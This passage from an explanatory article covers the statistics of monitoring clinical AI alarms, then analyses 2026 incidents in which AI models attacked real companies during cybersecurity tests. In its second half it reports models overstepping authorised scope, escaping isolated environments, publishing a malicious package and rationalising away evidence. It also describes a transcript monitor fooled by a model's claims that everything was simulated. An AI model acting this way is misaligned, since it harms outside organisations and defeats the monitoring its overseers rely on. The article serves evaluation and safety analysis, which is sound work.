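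The researchers offer several explanations, including a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, effects of the virus itself, and a change in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs. The drug change would undermine the analysis, which assumed that doctors' choices depended on nothing relevant beyond the score. If anaesthetists began giving one drug to patients who used to get none, the "untreated" group would have less nausea even if neither the model nor the patients had changed. The alert was a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the model had got worse.

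Monitoring raised no alert for a version of the model that was retrained after every 10 patients. But monitoring of this version began only in October 2020, after the suspected change, so the two versions' results aren't directly comparable.

### Withholding or delaying alarms

*Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) argues that once a model influences care, hospitals need causal methods to tell whether its predictions fail because treatment worked or because the model has deteriorated. The paper prefers random assignment where it is ethical and feasible.

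In the example, the hospital could hide a random 100 of the 1,000 alarms in the second year. If staff gave none of those patients early treatment, about 40 would deteriorate, compared with 13 of every 100 whose alarms staff saw. The 40% rate would show that the model's predictions were still correct, and the 27-point difference would show that the alarms were working. If staff treated some of the 100 early without seeing an alarm, the difference would still measure the effect of the alarms, but fewer would deteriorate, and their rate would reflect the treatment as well as the accuracy of the predictions.

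Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculated how many patients such a comparison needs. If a and b are the rates of harm in two equal groups, the number in each group at the usual 5% significance level is:

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

N is about 21 for rates of 40% and 13%, and about 2,600 for rates of 4% and 3%. These figures are optimistic, because with N patients per group the expected result only just reaches significance, so a real effect would go undetected about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many patients. Their own proposal is to assign the predictions themselves at random before anyone deploys a model. In a hospital, that could mean telling a doctor that a very sick patient is at low risk, which is harder to defend than saying nothing.

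The ethical objection to withholding alarms is that some patients will suffer harm that an alarm would have prevented. In the example, hiding 100 alarms leads to about 27 more deteriorations. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical, regulatory and clinical constraints can rule out untreated comparison groups.

The case for withholding an alarm from some patients is convincing when the alarm is new or doubtful, because nobody knows in advance whether it helps. Epic's first sepsis model failed to flag most cases before doctors acted, and its false alarms could have led to unnecessary antibiotics or drawn staff away from sicker patients. Patients without the alarm would still get ordinary care, including treatment whenever their doctors saw fit. The case is much weaker once good evidence shows a benefit. Feng and colleagues cite another sepsis alarm,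 TREWS, that led doctors to order antibiotics sooner and reduced deaths. A hospital could hardly justify withholding that alarm just to keep its dashboard accurate.

Researchers can also delay alarms instead of withholding them for good. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every hospital eventually gets the system, in random order. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes one such trial, in which four South Korean hospitals switched to an AI alarm for cardiac arrest between April 2025 and March 2026. The researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027. Patients at the last hospital still wait for the alarm, but some patients would wait anyway in a health system that can't install software everywhere at once. But with only four hospitals, a staffing change at one could noticeably distort the result.

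Models change faster than hospitals can run trials. *Just Trial Once* (2025) therefore looks for ways to validate updated models using an existing trial. It assumes that a model affects patients only through its output and its overall performance, which presumably influences how much staff trust it. A new screen layout that made staff ignore alarms would violate that assumption.

Hospitals can also estimate an alarm's effect without withholding alarms. Poursoltan and colleagues mention regression discontinuity, which suits alarms well because they trigger at a set score. At Michigan, patients whose scores peaked at 5 were probably much like those whose scores peaked at 6, except that only a 6 triggered an alarm. The comparison covers only patients near the cutoff, who may benefit less from an alarm than the sickest patients. It would also be misleading if staff could see the scores and were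 already watching patients at 5.

### What US regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far recommended monitoring mostly in general terms. In draft guidance quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, it wrote that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring a device's performance after it goes on sale. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found such plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools.

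On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices* lists performance metrics, triggers for reassessment and how people interact with the AI among the topics. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the agency had made new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance a priority for 2026 but had not yet released them. It also says the FDA has relaxed oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can review for themselves, which leaves more of the monitoring to hospitals.

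A general duty to watch for declining performance could even do harm. In the second year of the example, a manufacturer that compared scores with outcomes for all patients would have reported that the model was failing, and might have retrained or withdrawn it. The FDA knows about the problem, since it funded Feng and colleagues' work and several of its staff were co-authors. A useful rule would require manufacturers to record who received treatment and when, and to explain how their monitoring accounts for treatment.

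## Breaches at four laboratories: one testing contractor

In the summer of 2026, a single fault at one supplier led to incidents at four AI companies. This common cause was the same in every case, unlike road type or severity of illness, which vary from one trip or patient to the next. Between 30 July and 18 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each confirmed that one of its models had entered real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. All the tests used environments from the same contractor, Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests the security of advanced AI systems, but the incidents look like four independent failures in a table sorted by developer or by model.

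The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The test environments were connected to the internet, although they should have been sealed off and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told in their instructions that there was no internet access. When the models came across real companies online, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

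### How the breaches came to light

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its tests on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic found three incidents the next day and notified Irregular on 27 July. OpenAI (2026) says it was told about its own incident by Irregular on 29 July, so Anthropic's search probably helped uncover the other companies' cases.

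| Developer | When it learned of the breaches | When the public learned | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July (three), August (one) | 30 July, September | 4 |
| OpenAI | 29 July | 4 August | 1 |
| Meta | Late July | Early August | 1 |
| Google | Late July | 18 September | 3 |

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, writes that the incidents happened in May and that Irregular told the developers about them. But Anthropic says it found its own incidents, and it dates the earliest of the first three to April and the fourth to January. Google's three breaches did happen in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

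A database that dates incidents by publication would therefore show a surge in late summer because of when people started looking, although at least some of the breaches had happened months earlier. News of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic's search and may also have added to the July count of incidents gathered from X.

### One fault, many rows

The number of rows these events take up in a database depends on whether it lists contractors (one), developers (four), models (at least seven), incidents (nine) or test runs (at least 12). One of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5, also published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. A database with a row for each affected system would have even more rows.

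Related observations carry less information than independent ones. If n observations all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they are worth only this many independent observations when estimating an average:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine incidents give an effective sample size of 9 if ρ is 0, 5 if it is 0.1, 1.8 if it is 0.5, and 1 if it is 1. The right value of ρ depends on the question. The incidents count as a single observation of how often contractors leave a test environment open, no matter how many models reached real systems as a result. They provide more than one observation of how models behave once they reach those systems, because different models can respond differently to the same fault.

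Even separate runs may have influenced one another. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, attacked the same real company. The model found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. In one run, the model's output raised the possibility that an account on its list had been added for the exercise. These accounts may therefore have made the real company look more like part of the test.

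Treating clustered incidents as independent can also make a trend seem much more alarming than it is. Suppose each of four laboratories has a 5% chance of a breach in any year. If the breaches are independent, all four laboratories will have one in the same year only once in 160,000 years. A reader who assumed independence and saw this happen would reasonably conclude that something had changed, perhaps that the models had become far more dangerous. But if all four laboratories depend on one contractor, and that contractor has a 5% chance each year of a serious fault that causes a breach at all of them, four breaches will occur together about once in 20 years, even though the average is still 0.2 breaches a year.

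### Clustering and misplaced blame

A shared cause can make incidents cluster without leading anyone to blame the wrong factor. If every AI developer had sent the same number of test runs to Irregular, the fault would have caused a cluster of incidents, but comparisons between developers would still have been fair. Conversely, if each developer used a different contractor and some contractors were careless, the breaches would be independent, but the careless contractors' clients would appear to have more dangerous models.

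The Irregular case has both problems, because the fault affected several of Irregular's clients at once and could not affect other developers. Even if every model were equally likely to cause a breach in the faulty environment, a developer with more runs there should expect more breaches, and a developer that used another contractor should expect none.

A regulator who wants to know which companies test safely should count these breaches against the developers. The tracked factor is then the developer, and the contractor is a mediator, because choosing a supplier and checking its work are part of what a developer does. Someone who wants to know whose models are most dangerous should instead compare models within the same environment. The tracked factor is then the model, and the developer's testing programme is the common cause, because it determines both which models the developer tests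 and whether the environment is sealed.

### Was it really one issue?

Irregular has an obvious interest in a low count of breaches. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company described the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether other clients were affected. Google's breaches became public six weeks later.

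Irregular published its own account on 14 August. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) notes that the account gave no total for attacks on real systems. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, called the account heavy on "marketing spin" and said its ambiguous language made several compromises sound like one.

Irregular is probably right about the open connection. But SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to an issue in one evaluation scenario. Anthropic says each of its incidents involved a different challenge, and those challenges had different faults. In the Opus 4.7 challenge, the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. In another, the environment shut down the target while an internal research model was still trying to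 reach it. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's own software kept it running.

Name coincidences also occurred at OpenAI and Google, so they may be a second shared cause within the first. It is not publicly known whether the same real company was involved each time. Treating the breaches as "one issue" is reasonable when estimating how often contractors fail, but the companies whose systems the models entered were harmed separately.

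### Six runs in 141,006

In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six that had led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. This first search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator that has since agreed to investigate. Those transcripts included a seventh run that had led to a breach.

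Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The apparent rate has therefore fallen by a factor of nearly 3,000 since July, although the models did not change.

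Neither figure measures the chance that a model with an open connection will attack a real company. Calculating that would require the number of runs in which the connection was open, and ideally the number in which the model discovered it, but Anthropic gives neither. SC Media's columnist argues that customers should be able to ask a contractor, months later, which of their runs passed through a faulty configuration. Records kept for this purpose would also show how many runs had an open connection.

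The developers also differed in how they found and disclosed their incidents. Anthropic found its four by searching its own transcripts, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Google confirmed its breaches only after a newspaper reported them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says Google saw no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. Ranking developers by incident count would penalise the one that searched most thoroughly.

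The recording probability can also differ between models. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which uses a language model to review transcripts after the fact, would have caught the breaches. It would have flagged about 50% of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because it accepted Mythos 5's written claims that everything was simulated. Without those claims in the transcript, it would have flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions too. A dashboard based on this monitor would therefore have made Mythos 5 look much safer than Opus 4.7.

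### Models in the same faulty environment

All the models in Irregular's environment had an open connection, so the connection can't explain differences in their behaviour. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. It stopped once it realised the companies were real, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays a *Guardian* report. Opus 4.7 also recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but continued.

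This comparison is informative only if the tasks match. In one of Gemini's cases, as in Opus 4.7's, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Gemini's other two breaches began differently, and the models may have had different evidence about what they had reached.

By the reported counts, Gemini stopped in all three of its runs and Opus 4.7 in none of its four. If the two were equally likely to stop, the chance that all three stops would be Gemini's is 1 in 35, or about 3%. But Opus 4.7's runs all used the same task and target. If those runs count as one observation, the chance rises to 1 in 4. The account of Gemini's behaviour also comes from Google, which has an interest in how its model is judged.

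A single stop can be misleading. In July, Anthropic reported that its internal research model, the newest of the three models it discussed, had stopped attacking after identifying its target as real. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. It later reran the model from the point where it had stopped, for up to 10 actions each time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns.

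A model with a low chance of stopping at any one point may still stop eventually. If the research model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of 10 actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

### Reruns that change the evidence

A rerun restarts a model from a chosen point in a recorded run. The history up to that point is the same each time, so a researcher can change one detail and attribute any consistent difference in behaviour to that change. Observational comparisons between developers don't offer this control. In Opus 4.7's case, Anthropic changed what the model could see about the real company.

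| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Added notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Operator's instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

The model's behaviour changed when it learned that it had no permission, but hardly at all when it recognised that the company was real. Most of the actions it still took after the notice only read information. When researchers paused the original run and questioned the model, it said 75% of the time that it was authorised, usually because it thought the company was part of the exercise. Gemini and Opus 4.7 may therefore have differed more in what they thought they were allowed to do there than in whether they recognised a real company.

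Mythos 5 responded differently. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the target was real made the model more likely to write that it might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%, but the model still went ahead in about 45% of reruns. After an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, the model dropped its original plan in every rerun, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

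When Anthropic gave the research model an option to end an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. This supports the view that the design of the tests contributed to the breaches. Anthropic now asks testing partners to confirm that each challenge has a solution and to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that no access exists (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

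These reruns still can't show how often such situations arise. In reruns longer than one turn, simulated responses also replaced those of the real systems. Because each rerun began partway through a transcript, the model may have continued harmful behaviour that it would not have started by itself.

### Reruns that change the model

Anthropic also gave the same recorded histories to other models and checked whether they went ahead on the next turn. The table shows roughly how often the original model and the two newest models did not go ahead.

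| Recorded incident | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

The newer models mostly look better, but the choice of incidents favours them. Anthropic had these transcripts because the original models had gone wrong in them. Mythos 5.1 would probably look worse on transcripts in which it had gone wrong itself. Opus 5's results range from almost 0% to 100%, so a single safety rating would describe it poorly.

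To avoid starting from another model's history, Anthropic built a simulated version of the test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Another AI system, the auditor, played the environment and actively tried to draw out misconduct. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The 82% figure is not the rate at which Mythos 5 attacked real companies in its tests at Irregular.

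The difference between the models is too large to be due to chance. If Anthropic's figure of 150 runs means 150 for each model, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 is about 76% to 88%. The comparison holds the type of task fixed and removes Irregular's particular mistakes, so it is good evidence that Mythos 5 behaves worse than the newer models in this kind of simulation.

Results from the replica are weaker evidence about behaviour on the real internet. In every harmful run, the models had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, which Anthropic calls a confounding fact. A model that is better at spotting simulations might do more harm in the replica but behave well when its target is real. The auditor also responds to what each model does, so two models may face quite different situations by the end of a run.

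The models' ranking also changes with the scenario. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models across all the replications. But in a test of whether models try to leave a restricted environment during ordinary coding work, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. None of the models reproduced a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack.

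### Operational failure or model disposition?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the environment was more at fault than the models' dispositions. The models had been told they had no internet access, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to believe that what they found was simulated. By 31 August, the company described a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

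The September assessment also criticised the July interpretation for relying too much on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Anthropic had shown the outputs from Mythos 5's run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the evidence, but once it had settled on a plan, it usually explained the evidence away or ignored it.

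A training experiment provides more direct evidence that disposition matters. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it with more exercises that reward a model for respecting boundaries. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Both versions had the same starting point, so prior differences between models can't explain the gap. All the scenarios were simulated, and the 60 runs per version came from only 12 of them, which makes the result less precise than 60 independent runs would suggest.

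Google's view was closer to Anthropic's first one. It said its breaches were not a sign of Gemini acting against its training. Constantin similarly distinguishes four laboratories losing control of their models, which would concern capability, from one misconfigured environment, which concerns the management of suppliers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also blames the evaluation supply chain.

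The open connection explains why four laboratories had breaches in the same period, but not how the models should have behaved once they were online. Sealing the environments would have prevented all nine incidents, and models that reliably checked whether they had permission might have done so too. Each incident needed both causes, so the incidents can't meaningfully be divided into a contractor's share and a model's share.

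### Two cases without Irregular

Two other incidents from the same summer did not involve this contractor, so they help show which problems occur without it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's internal tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute found models acting outside the scope of tests it was running itself.

| | Irregular's tests | UK institute's tests | OpenAI's internal test |
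|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Blocked except for software packages, until the models broke out |
| Cyber safeguards | Off or reduced | Off | Off |
| Simulated targets shared names with real companies | In some cases | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI describes the environment in its internal test as highly isolated. The models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas Irregular's environment had an open connection. OpenAI and Martin both treat the two cases as separate, but Antena 3 lists the Hugging Face attack among Irregular's incidents. That would add an independent failure to the cluster and overstate the contractor's responsibility.

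The UK institute had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It specified which networks were in scope and named some systems that were not, but it didn't tell the models how they could use the internet. It identified 19 events outside the permitted scope in an evaluation that began on 25 July. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's testing.

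Ranking the laboratories by the split of 17 to 2 would require the number of runs for each. The events were also not all independent, since in one of them GPT-5.6 Sol used access details that another laboratory's agent had left in public.

Both cases are evidence that Irregular's mistake was not the whole problem. In each, models went beyond their authorised targets although nobody had misconfigured the internet connection, and at the UK institute the models had not been told that the internet was unavailable. But all three settings involved cybersecurity tests in which models had to attack something with their usual safeguards off or reduced. Anthropic says such tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they reward persistence and are run many thousands of times. The type of test may therefore be another common cause, and removing Irregular from the comparison does not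 rule it out.
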